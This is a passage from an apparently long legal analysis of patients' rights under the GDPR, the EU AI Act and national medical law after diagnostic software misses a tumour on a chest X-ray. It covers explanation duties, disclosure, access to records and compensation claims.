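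Chanda and colleagues found a similar danger in citations. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone and then with CORA's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought at least one source supported CORA did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because CORA had already persuaded them.

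In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI that combines several types of data, written explanations also made the advice more persuasive without making participants better at judging it. The explanations led participants to follow correct advice more often, in 74.6% of cases rather than 69.9%. Participants overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

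Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested this danger directly by experiment. Two had positive results, two negative, one mixed and one null. Both positive studies made the doctor compare alternatives. One presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. They had only 10 and 16 participants, so a hospital should treat this approach as promising but unproven. It should not count a heatmap as a safeguard against automation bias.

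### What the hospital could give the patient in version B

In version B, where software alone cleared the film, the hospital must explain the result to a layperson who wants to know why nobody found the tumour. The explanation can be short. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues that explanations in medicine should be sufficient for the people who need them, not exhaustive. The Court of Justice also cites the data protection authorities' advice to explain the rationale or criteria behind a decision simply, with "real, tangible examples".

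With the invented scores used above, the hospital could write:

> Software cleared your chest X-ray, and no radiologist read it. The software had only the image, not your age, your smoking history or the reason for your visit. It gives every image a score from 0 to 100, and yours scored 8. Our hospital chose to send only images that score 10 or more to a radiologist. With a limit of 8, a radiologist would have read your X-ray. In a test, two of the 348 X-rays that the software cleared were abnormal. It misses small tumours more often than larger changes. We have run your image through the same version of the software again with the shadow covered, and the score fell from 8 to 1. The shadow did raise your score, but not enough to reach our limit. A radiologist has now read the X-ray, and we enclose the report.

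The first paragraph contains the core of what the GDPR requires: which data the software used, what procedure it applied and how the score led to the result. It also allows the patient to contest the hospital's choice of limit and its omission of the smoking history.

The hospital may also have to explain why the film scored only 8, but this is less certain. Complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, but the Court of Justice did not say what to do when no short explanation is fully accurate. The test with the shadow covered is a sensible answer because its result is a fact about the program that an expert can reproduce, unlike a story about what the software "thought". The hospital should add that covering part of an image can itself affect the score.

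The error rate and the new reading go beyond the logic of the decision, but they are probably the most useful parts of the letter for the patient. The new reading also serves as human intervention under Article 22(3). Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A letter that described only the network would support their argument.

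A heatmap is optional and could do harm if the hospital sent it alone. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnoses in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the software, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A patient who asks for an explanation after the X-ray but before anyone has found the cancer might take an image of apparently clear lungs as proof of health and not seek further care. If the hospital includes a heatmap, it should explain that the colours show what influenced the score, not whether the lungs are healthy.

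The hospital can write such a letter only if it still has the original image, the score, the limit in force that day and access to the same version of the software. Manufacturers update their programs, and 14 months later a newer version might well give the same image a score of 30. An explanation based on that version would not describe the hospital's original decision.

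## What do the AI Act and medical law add to the right to an explanation?

If a radiologist read a patient's X-ray with the software's mark in view (version A), the patient probably cannot demand an explanation of the software under the GDPR, because the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human makes the final decision, but it covers only certain listed uses of AI, which exclude most diagnostic software. Medical law helps this patient more in some countries. In France and Italy, patients are entitled to know that AI is used in their care, though not how it works.

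### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first ground applies when a product safety law listed in Annex I covers the system, or a product in which it is a safety component, and requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list and requires this assessment for software in class IIa or above. The law firm Taylor Wessing therefore concludes that most medical AI is automatically high-risk, including software for diagnostic imaging. qXR and Oxipit's program are high-risk on this basis because both are in class IIb. Some class I software, which manufacturers certify themselves, may not be high-risk.

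The second route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. The areas include policing, employment and access to essential services, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. Classification depends on the purpose for which the manufacturer offers the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system remains high-risk even if a human reviewer is added, although a system that performs only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt.

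Most of the healthcare uses are in point 5 of Annex III. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples:

- Eligibility for public services, including healthcare: a program that helps decide who qualifies for a mammogram, or how to divide limited hours of home care.
- Life and health insurance: a program that predicts medical costs in order to set premiums. A program that only handles claims is not covered.
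- Emergencies: a program that sorts emergency calls or ranks patients in an emergency department.

### Only the listed uses carry a right to an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article applies to decisions based on the output of "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. The person affected can demand an explanation from the deployer, which here is the hospital that uses the system.

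Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to the use of such a system, even if it only assists a human decision. This duty also covers only systems in Annex III. Other duties in Article 26, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs, apply to all high-risk systems, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page shows. Since the legislators distinguished Annex III systems from other high-risk systems within the same article, a patient could hardly argue that they left out Annex I by accident.

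Oddly, patients have a right to an explanation when a program decides who sees the emergency doctor first, but not when a program contributes to a radiologist missing a tumour. One possible justification is that people need reasons to challenge a refusal of a service, while testing and certification protect them better against an unsafe product. But an X-ray wrongly read as clear can keep a patient from further care just as effectively as a refusal.

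The AI Act will still help patients indirectly. Article 13 requires manufacturers of all high-risk systems to tell deployers about their systems' accuracy and known limitations, and a hospital can use this information when it writes to a patient. The logs may help less. Hospitals must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the invented case, doctors found the tumour after 14 months, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them.

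### Triage devices, X-ray queues and biometric data

An emergency triage program can also be a medical device, for instance if it assesses symptoms. The European Commission's draft is ambiguous about such programs. One paragraph classifies them as high-risk "also" under Annex I, which suggests that both annexes apply. Another places triage systems that are not medical devices under Annex III, which suggests that the two annexes exclude each other. In that case, patients would lose their right to an explanation if the program was a medical device.

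Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that both routes apply at once. The AI Act supports this view. Article 86 depends only on whether Annex III lists the system, and an amendment of July 2026 sets out how to certify systems that fall under both annexes, which would be unnecessary if no system could fall under both.

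Version C, in which the software orders the queue of X-rays, resembles triage but is probably not emergency triage. The patient had a persistent cough, and the draft guidelines exclude appointment scheduling partly because it does not involve life-threatening emergencies. The answer might differ if the X-rays came from an emergency department.

At a public hospital, the patient in version C could also rely on the Annex III entry for public services. The European Commission treats that entry as covering a program that divides home-care hours among people already entitled to them, and a radiology queue similarly divides radiologists' limited time among patients already entitled to have their scans read. The hospital would reply that it is providing ordinary medical care, not assessing eligibility for a public service. The hospital probably has the better argument, because the Annex III list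 is exhaustive.

Osborne Clarke points to another entry in Annex III, for systems that categorise people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data. Under the draft guidelines, this includes a program that infers the stage of a disease from a patient's gait, and recordings of the heart's electrical activity count as biometric data. The AI Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers data from "specific technical processing relating to the physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" of a person, so it could also cover a digital chest X-ray.

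On this reading, the patient in version A could demand an explanation after all. A court would probably hesitate to accept it, because the limit in Article 86 would then have almost no effect in medicine. But there seems little reason to give patients an explanation when software infers a disease from their walk but not when it infers one from an image of their lungs.

### How Article 86 differs from the GDPR right

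| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on the output of an Annex III system, with or without human involvement; it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The "role of the AI system" in reaching the decision, and what the decision mainly consisted of |
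| Who must answer | The controller | The deployer |
| Healthcare example | Software clears an X-ray that no human reads | A nurse ranks emergency patients with the help of software |

The hospital is usually both controller and deployer, so the patient writes to the same place under either law.

Suppose the patient with the tumour had gone to an emergency department coughing blood. A program recommended low priority, a nurse considered the case and agreed, and the patient waited nine hours. The GDPR right would not apply, because the nurse made a real decision. Once Article 86 has practical effect, the hospital would have to explain what the program contributed and why the patient was given low priority, including the nurse's part in the decision, which an account of the software's logic would leave out.

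It is less clear whether the hospital must also explain why the program recommended low priority. A narrow reading of "the role of the AI system" might require only a statement that the program made a recommendation and the nurse followed it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Court of Justice used a similar test for "meaningful information" in the GDPR. Article 86 also requires "meaningful" explanations, so a court would probably require the hospital to name at least the main factors behind the recommendation.

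Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR right does not. Patients often can't tell which law applies, because they don't know whether a nurse or doctor really reviewed the software's output, but they can rely on both rights in one letter.

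### When the duties begin

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

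The duty to inform people under Article 26(11) was postponed to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a chapter that the legislators did not postpone. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that this date still holds for provisions that the amendment did not postpone. Formally, therefore, patients have had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026.

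A hospital has two good arguments against a patient who invokes the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act now. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from December 2027, so arguably no system yet counts as high-risk, as Article 86 requires. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

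This exemption could last a long time because it covers every unit of a product model once the manufacturer has lawfully sold one. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage program in 2029 and still be exempt because the manufacturer first sold that model in 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many public hospitals, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

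### The plan to move medical devices out

Manufacturers wanted to deal with AI requirements only through the Medical Device Regulation. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament proposed moving that regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few provisions of the AI Act apply. The compromise of 7 May 2026 moved only the rules on machinery, so the Medical Device Regulation stayed in Section A. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 16 June, replaced its earlier amendments and matches the final regulation.

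Medical devices thus remain under both regimes, but by 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where manufacturers can follow equivalent requirements in product law instead of the AI Act's. It can do this for Article 13, on information for hospitals, but not for Articles 26 and 86.

A revision of the Medical Device Regulation could still achieve what Parliament's amendment did not. The European Commission proposed the revision on 16 December 2025 (Marcelo Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). Taylor Wessing explains that the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. Certification under device law would then cover the AI-specific requirements.

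This would not take away a right to an explanation from the patient in version A, because Article 86 probably does not cover the X-ray software anyway. But emergency patients could lose one, because Article 86 currently does not apply to products listed in Section B. It might therefore not cover a triage program that is a medical device, even though Annex III lists emergency triage. Hospitals' duties to oversee AI devices and keep their logs would also disappear unless device law replaced them.

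The proposal would also relax the risk classes for certain devices. Osborne Clarke notes that changing the classes for software could alter which products need an independent assessment, and therefore which count as high-risk under Annex I. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the European Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. The member states must also agree, so the text may still change.

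### Must a doctor tell the patient about the software?

Medical law concerns what patients need to know before they agree to an examination or treatment, rather than why a computer reached a certain result.

The Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine, requires "appropriate information as to the purpose and nature of the intervention", as well as its consequences and risks. It does not mention AI, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. France and Spain have ratified it, but Germany has not signed it.

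National laws are more detailed. Section 630e of the German Civil Code requires doctors to explain everything material to the patient's consent, including the risks of a procedure and its prospects of success. They must also mention alternatives if several equally suitable and customary methods differ substantially in their risks or chances of recovery.

In a German case, surgeons used a robot called Robodoc to mill a patient's thigh bone for an artificial hip, and the operation damaged a nerve. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that doctors who use a new method that is not yet generally established must tell the patient that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost, because the surgeons had warned of nerve damage, the risk that materialised.

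A hospital could argue that X-ray software differs from Robodoc because consent protects the patient's body, and the X-ray examination is physically the same whoever reads the image. This argument is convincing in version A, where a radiologist still reads the image and the software is an additional aid. It is weaker in version B, because an X-ray is useful only if someone or something interprets it correctly. A patient could reasonably consider it material that no human reads the image, particularly while such software is new. The hospital will normally have to mention this anyway to obtain explicit consent under the GDPR.

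In version C, the delay matters more to the patient than the software that caused it. Whether software or a clerk arranged the queue, a doctor who knows that reports take three months should tell a patient with alarming symptoms, so that the patient can press for an earlier reading or go elsewhere.

German law also requires doctors who can see circumstances that suggest a treatment error to tell the patient about them if the patient asks, or if this is necessary to avert a danger to health (section 630c). So if a doctor looks at the old X-ray once the cancer is known and sees an obvious tumour, the doctor must answer honestly when the patient asks whether someone missed it. That answer may be more useful to the patient than an account of the software's logic, and the duty applies equally in version A.

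### The French and Italian statutes

France has required disclosure since its bioethics law of 2021. Article L. 4001-3 of the public health code covers medical devices whose algorithms were trained on large amounts of data. A health professional who decides to use one for prevention, diagnosis or care must ensure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation. The article applies whether or not the software decides alone, so it covers version A.

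The French article also requires designers to make the algorithm's operation explainable to "users", who are normally the health professionals. A radiologist may therefore be entitled to an explanation that the patient cannot demand. The article does not cover software that only applies a fixed formula, like the ward score described earlier, because it has not learned from data.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is broader but less specific. Article 7 gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in healthcare, whether or not the system is a medical device. It does not specify when they should receive this information or whether it must include how the system works. Article 13 requires professionals to tell their clients, in clear, simple and exhaustive language, about the AI systems they use. This seems to include doctors in private practice, but it is less clear whether it applies to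 a radiologist employed by a public hospital, whom the patient did not hire.

### Should disclosure be routine?

The best reason to tell every patient that software was used is that other rights depend on knowing it. Patients who don't know that software cleared their X-ray will not ask for a human reading or an explanation. Disclosure also takes little effort, and patients who discover the software only after an error may suspect that the hospital hid it.

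One argument against disclosing the use of AI is that doctors do not list every tool they use. Laboratory machines analyse blood automatically, and digital X-ray equipment has long processed images before anyone sees them. As AI spreads through hospitals, patients will learn almost nothing from a general notice that "we use AI", and another paragraph on the admission form may distract them from a risk that matters more. Disclosure also gives patients no real choice if the hospital offers no alternative. After an error, a hospital might even cite the notice to suggest that the patient had accepted the risk.

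These objections apply more to vague notices than to disclosure itself. When software replaces a human reader, the patient should know beforehand and be able to choose a human. When it only assists, a line in the radiology report naming the program, its result and the person who read the film would be enough. This line would not burden the patient before the examination, and it would be available if something later turned out to be wrong.

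Applied to the missed tumour, and assuming that the AI Act's postponed duties already apply, the rules lead to these results:

| | AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | General rules on informed consent | French and Italian statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: radiologist sees the software's mark | No notice or explanation, unless courts treat X-rays as biometric data | Probably no duty to mention the software | The patient is entitled to know about the software |
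| Version B: software alone clears the film | Same as version A, but the GDPR gives a right to an explanation | Probably a duty to say that no radiologist will read the film | The patient is entitled to know; Italian law also reserves the decision to medical professionals |
| Version C: software orders the queue | Probably none; arguable for emergency patients or at a public hospital | A duty to warn of a dangerous delay, whatever its cause | The patient is probably entitled to know about the software |

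## Can a patient use the GDPR to obtain evidence and compensation after an AI error?

A harmed patient can get evidence through the GDPR more easily than compensation. Article 15 entitles patients to a free copy of their medical records, even if they want it in order to sue. Article 82 gives a right to compensation, but only for damage caused by an infringement of the GDPR. In version B, where software clears the X-ray and no human reads it, the infringement may be obvious, but the patient may still be unable to prove that the infringement made the cancer worse.

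### A free copy of the medical record

In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient suspected that a dentist had made mistakes and asked for a copy of the records to prepare a claim. The dentist wanted the patient to pay for the copy, as the German Civil Code allowed. Recital 63 of the GDPR describes the right of access as a way for people to learn how their data are processed and check that the processing is lawful. A patient looking for evidence of malpractice has a different aim, so it was doubtful whether the right applied.

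The Court of Justice decided for the patient. Article 15 does not require people to give reasons for a request, and a recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks. The first copy is therefore free whatever the patient wants it for, and a member state may not make patients pay for it merely to protect the finances of doctors and dentists.

The copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. If the patient could not check from extracts that the data are complete and correct, the hospital must provide whole documents. Medical records include diagnoses, examination results, doctors' assessments and treatments, so a hospital cannot reply with only "chest X-ray, normal".

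The GDPR protects only living people. If the patient with the missed tumour dies, relatives' access to the records depends on national law. The German Civil Code, for example, lets heirs see the records to pursue financial claims.

### What the patient can learn about the software

The patient's own data include the X-ray, the program's mark on it, any score the hospital stored, and the X-ray's place in the queue. Two judgments from 2023 extend this in ways that help patients after an AI error.

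*Pankki S* concerned a Finnish bank customer who wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that people may learn when and why someone consulted their data, but may learn the employees' names only if they need them to exercise their GDPR rights and the employees' own rights are taken into account. For a patient in version B, the most important evidence would be a hospital log showing that no one opened the film between the software's result and the report, which would mean the decision was solely automated. In version A, the same log could show that the radiologist had the film open for only four seconds.

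In *RW v Österreichische Post*, the Court held that a person may generally demand to know exactly who received their data, not just a category of recipient such as "IT companies". A patient whose medical images went to a supplier's servers can therefore find out who else to sue. The patient cannot identify the manufacturer this way if the program ran on the hospital's own computers, because the manufacturer received no data.

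Article 15 does not cover information that relates to the program and not to the patient, such as test results, training data or complaints from other hospitals. Patients need the disclosure rules of product liability law to obtain it. The threshold is part of the logic of the decision, so the patient can demand it in version B but probably not in version A.

Patients should ask early, because hospitals may lawfully delete logs. Under Article 18, a patient can also require the hospital to keep data that it no longer needs but that the patient needs for a legal claim.

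### Can a hospital refuse the request as abusive?

Article 12(5) lets a controller refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In March 2026 the Court of Justice held that even a first request can be excessive. A man living in Austria had subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for his data 13 days later (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, press release, 2026). The optician refused, claiming that he systematically did this to collect compensation. He demanded at least €1,000.

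A controller in that position must show that the person made the request to create the conditions for compensation artificially, rather than to find out about the processing and check its lawfulness. A history of similar requests and claims against other companies can count as evidence. According to *CJEU*, a note on the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the controller bears a high burden of proof.

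This should not affect a genuine patient. Someone who had an X-ray for a persistent cough did not have it in order to sue, and the harm occurred before the request for records. *FT v DW* still protects a patient who asks for records to find out whether they have a claim for a real injury.

The European Commission's proposed amendment of November 2025 was more dangerous for patients. According to the legal news site Mondaq, it would let controllers refuse access where someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The patient in *FT v DW* had such a purpose. Mondaq notes that the request would still have to be manifestly unfounded or excessive, and considers the practical effect speculative. But a new recital would require controllers to prove abuse only to a "reasonable level". EDRi (2026) objected that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering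 unlawful processing, discrimination and profiling. In a parallel from employment, Uber drivers have used access requests to defend workers' rights, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), which reports on a European Trade Union Institute study of the proposal.

The member states chose narrower wording. Under the Council of the EU's draft of 21 May 2026, a controller may refuse an access request if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention". The article no longer refers to purposes other than data protection. The accompanying recital, which the Council repeated in its June draft, also seems to drop the lower standard of proof and a sentence that treated overly broad requests as excessive. That sentence would have disadvantaged patients in particular, because someone who doesn't know which program analysed their X-ray can hardly ask for anything more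 specific than "everything about my X-ray".

Two of the recital's examples of abuse could still cause trouble:

- *Offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.* A patient's lawyer who negotiates a settlement should therefore not offer to drop the access request as part of the deal.
- *Intending to "adversely affect a judicial procedure".* A hospital might argue that a patient who uses Article 15 during a lawsuit is evading the court's own rules on evidence. The better reading is that the phrase means obstructing the court, because a patient who obtains accurate records helps it reach the right result.

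White's summary of the Council's October position does not mention access requests, so the final wording may differ from the June draft. Until the law changes, *FT v DW* and the Brillen Rottler judgment determine what a patient can obtain.

### The three conditions for compensation

Compensation under Article 82 requires an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between the two. The Court of Justice set out these conditions in *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023). The Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies and inferred that UI favoured a certain party. It did not share the inference with anyone, but he was upset and claimed €1,000.

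The Court held that an infringement alone does not entitle a claimant to compensation, because the claimant must have suffered actual damage. But national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. A patient can therefore claim for real but moderate distress at learning that no doctor looked at the film.

In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (2023), ZQ claimed €20,000 from his employer, a German medical service that assesses patients for health insurers. His own insurer had ordered a report on his incapacity for work, and the service prepared it and obtained information from his doctor. The Court held that liability under Article 82 depends on fault, but that the law presumes the controller's fault unless the controller proves that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Compensation must make good the loss in full but may not punish, so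 the seriousness of a hospital's fault does not affect the amount it owes.

The presumption helps patients, who usually have to prove carelessness themselves under ordinary medical liability rules. A hospital cannot easily rebut it by blaming its staff. In *juris* (2024), a company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected, and argued that an employee had ignored instructions. The Court held that this was not enough to exempt the company.

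More recent cases deal mainly with what counts as damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. The Court of Justice of the EU held that fear or annoyance can be damage if the claimant proves both the feelings and their connection to the infringement. According to the Court, non-material damage also includes, in principle, losing control of one's data or being uncertain whether someone has processed them. But a claimant whose own conduct is the determining cause of the damage receives no compensation. A hospital could try this argument against a patient who ignored worsening symptoms for a year, but the argument would be weak if the patient stayed away because the hospital had reported the X-ray as normal.

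Awards for distress or loss of control can be small. In January 2025 the EU's General Court, applying the parallel rules for EU institutions, awarded €400 to a man after the European Commission caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that €100 might be adequate for mere loss of control over data copied from Facebook. Awards need not be small, since the Court of Justice held in *Scalable Capital* (2024) that damage from a data breach is not by its nature less significant than physical injury. But a patient who lost 14 months of cancer treatment wants compensation for the illness itself, and can get it only if the infringement contributed to the illness.

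### Which infringements could be involved?

| Possible infringement | Can the patient prove it? | Did it cause the delayed diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision without explicit consent or an authorising law (Article 22) | Usually easy in version B, because the hospital must prove the consent | Possibly, if a radiologist would have found the tumour |
| No explanation, or a false one (Article 15) | Easy if the hospital refused; hard if it gave a plausible but false account | No, if the patient asked only after the diagnosis |
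| Inaccurate data (Article 5(1)(d)) | Easy for a film filed under the wrong name; disputed for a wrong diagnosis | Often yes |
| No impact assessment (Article 35) | Fairly easy, since the authority can ask for the document | Only if the assessment would have changed what the hospital did |

If a patient who receives no explanation has to hire an expert to find out what a proper answer would have revealed, a court could treat the expert's fee as material damage. Until the Brillen Rottler judgment, it was uncertain whether Article 82 covered such cases, because its second paragraph refers to damage caused by *processing*, and refusing to answer a request is arguably not processing. The judgment confirmed that a breach of the right of access can give a right to compensation.

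The GDPR requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of health data, but failing to carry one out does not by itself injure anyone. In *UZ* (2023), a case about a German asylum file, the Court held that failing to keep a record of processing activities does not make the processing unlawful in the sense that gives a person the right to have the data erased. A court might reason similarly about a missing impact assessment.

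The patient would have a stronger argument by showing what the assessment would have led to. In version C, where software orders the queue, any competent assessment would have covered what happens to films at the bottom. If hospitals that considered this question introduced a daily check, the patient could argue that omitting the assessment caused the delay.

### Is a wrong diagnosis inaccurate data?

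Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and obliges controllers to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". If a report that wrongly records a cancerous lung as normal breaches this principle, almost any recorded misdiagnosis could support a GDPR claim, including the one in version A.

Some errors clearly fall under the principle. A hospital that files the film under another patient's name, records the wrong age or copies a breathing rate from an earlier round has stored inaccurate data. If this causes the software to reach a wrong result, both the infringement and its effect are plain.

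The harder case is an accurate film that the program or the radiologist misinterprets. The patient can argue that "no abnormality" is a statement about their lung, and that it was false when the hospital recorded it. Under Article 5, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A radiology report is meant to guide treatment, and a report that misses an abnormality misdirects it. The Court of Justice used the same criterion in *Deldits* (2025), where it held that Hungary had to correct a refugee's gender entry in the asylum register. The entry's purpose was to identify the person, so the authorities had to record the gender that the refugee lived in.

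The hospital can reply that a diagnosis is an assessment made with the evidence available at the time. Its best authority is *Nowak* (2017), which concerned an accountancy exam in Ireland. The Court held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but that the candidate's wrong answers are not "inaccurate", because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew. The Court's examples of inaccuracy were mixed-up scripts, missing pages and comments that failed to record what the examiner thought. On this view, a report is accurate if it correctly records what the radiologist concluded.

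The exam is an imperfect comparison, because an exam script is meant to reveal mistakes and an X-ray report is not. The examiner's comments are closer to a diagnosis, but the Court's example concerned whether the comments matched the examiner's opinion, not whether that opinion was right. The Court did not consider an assessment that a biopsy could later disprove.

The statement "the program gave this film a score of 8" is true even if the program performed badly. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, the heart-disease profile mentioned earlier is also not necessarily inaccurate if the patient never becomes ill, because it states only a probability. But "chest X-ray: normal", sent to the patient's doctor without qualification, is no longer a statement about probability. In version B, it also isn't based on a professional's opinion, so the hospital would find it harder to defend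 as a judgment reached in good faith.

Courts will probably still hesitate to treat a wrong diagnosis as an infringement in itself. Combined with the presumption of fault, that reading would shift the burden of proof in nearly every misdiagnosis case in Europe, since all hospitals now record diagnoses electronically. There is little sign that EU legislators meant a brief requirement for accurate data to change medical liability so broadly. The patient's argument is strongest where a program alone produced the result and the hospital reported it as fact.

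The accuracy principle has more effect after someone discovers the error. The hospital should then add the correct finding, so that the next doctor does not rely on the old report. It should keep the original, which shows why nobody treated the patient and is the patient's main evidence. If the hospital leaves the report uncorrected and another doctor postpones treatment because of it, the patient has a much clearer claim for that further delay.

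### From the infringement to the illness

In version B the patient can probably prove an infringement with a file that lacks a signed consent form and a log showing that no human opened the film. Proving the causal link requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the hospital had obeyed the GDPR.

One of the hospital's two lawful options was to ask for explicit consent. If the patient had agreed, the software would still have cleared the film. Many legal systems let a defendant argue that lawful conduct would have led to the same harm, but the defendant must usually prove it. A hospital that never asked will find it hard to show that this patient would have agreed, unless nearly all its patients do.

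The other option was to have a radiologist read the film, in which case the patient must show that the radiologist would have noticed the tumour. In the English trial, human readers found something abnormal in only 40% of the cancer patients' films that the program had classified as normal. The figure should be higher for the invented patient, whose tumour was visible, but radiologists miss visible tumours too. There is then the medical question of whether treatment 14 months earlier would have made a difference.

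Suppose an expert estimates a 70% chance that a radiologist would have found the tumour, and a 70% chance that early treatment would then have prevented the patient's present condition. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A court that asks whether the infringement more likely than not caused the harm would have to dismiss this part of the claim. German courts normally require even more certainty for the first link between a breach and an injury. Some countries compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, which would help this patient.

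The presumption in Article 82(3) concerns the hospital's responsibility for the event, not the link between the infringement and the damage, so it does not fill this gap. National evidence rules apply to that link, provided they do not make it practically impossible to obtain compensation.

A hospital might also argue, not very convincingly, that Article 22 protects people's dignity and autonomy but not their physical health. Recital 71 calls for measures to minimise the risk of errors in profiling, and Recital 75 includes physical damage among the risks of data processing. A patient harmed because no human checked a machine's mistake has suffered a harm that human review is meant to prevent. However, the Court's main rulings on Article 82 concern distress, leaked data and loss of control over data, so a claim for a worsened cancer would be a new kind of claim.

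Causation can be easier to prove in version C because a radiologist eventually read the film, so what a radiologist would have seen is less speculative. The hospital's records also show when the film would have been read without the software. If 1,500 films were waiting when the patient's arrived and the department read 100 a day in order of arrival, it would have reached the patient's film after 15 working days. The patient then has to prove only the medical effect of the extra delay. However, it is less certain than in version B that the ranking infringed Article 22.

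### Hospital, supplier or developer?

The hospital is the controller and therefore the main defendant. It is liable for the unlawful automated decision even if the program had a hidden defect, because it chose to let the software clear films alone and the defect does not excuse its failure to ask for consent.

A supplier that runs the software as a processor is liable only if it broke duties that the GDPR imposes specifically on processors, or acted outside the hospital's lawful instructions. Neither condition is met when a program misses a tumour while running exactly as the hospital instructed. But suppose the supplier raised the detection threshold without asking the hospital, and the patient's film scored between the old threshold and the new one. The supplier would then have departed from its instructions, and that change alone would have caused the program to miss the tumour.

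The hospital and the supplier are joint controllers if they decide together why and how to use the data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice limited joint responsibility to the operations that both parties actually determine. If the two agree to use patients' films to improve the next version of the program, they are joint controllers for that use, but the agreement would not make the supplier answerable for clearing the film. Where both are responsible for the same damage, the patient can claim full compensation from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other.

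A developer that sells a hospital software to run on the hospital's own computers normally has no liability under the GDPR, even if poor training data caused the error, because it does not process the patient's data, either for itself or for the hospital. Recital 78 only encourages producers to consider data protection when they design products. However, the Court held in *IAB Europe* (2024) that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data if it influences the processing for its own purposes. IAB Europe had set binding rules for how its members handled people's preferences, which is much more influence than a developer has by selling a hospital a tool. The patient's claim against such a developer belongs under product liability law.

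Even a supplier that receives the films may deny handling personal data if the hospital replaced the patients' names with codes, as the hospitals in the English trial did. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. The Commission wanted to add a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data, but White reports that the member states kept the existing definition. The hospital is still liable because it can always identify its own patients.

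In an explanatory note from April 2026, the Council of the EU proposes that processors must build data protection into their services, a duty that now binds only controllers. The supplier of a hosted service might then face a claim under Article 82 if the service's design made it easy to attach one patient's result to another patient's image. The proposal would not affect developers who process no data.

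### Fines go to the state

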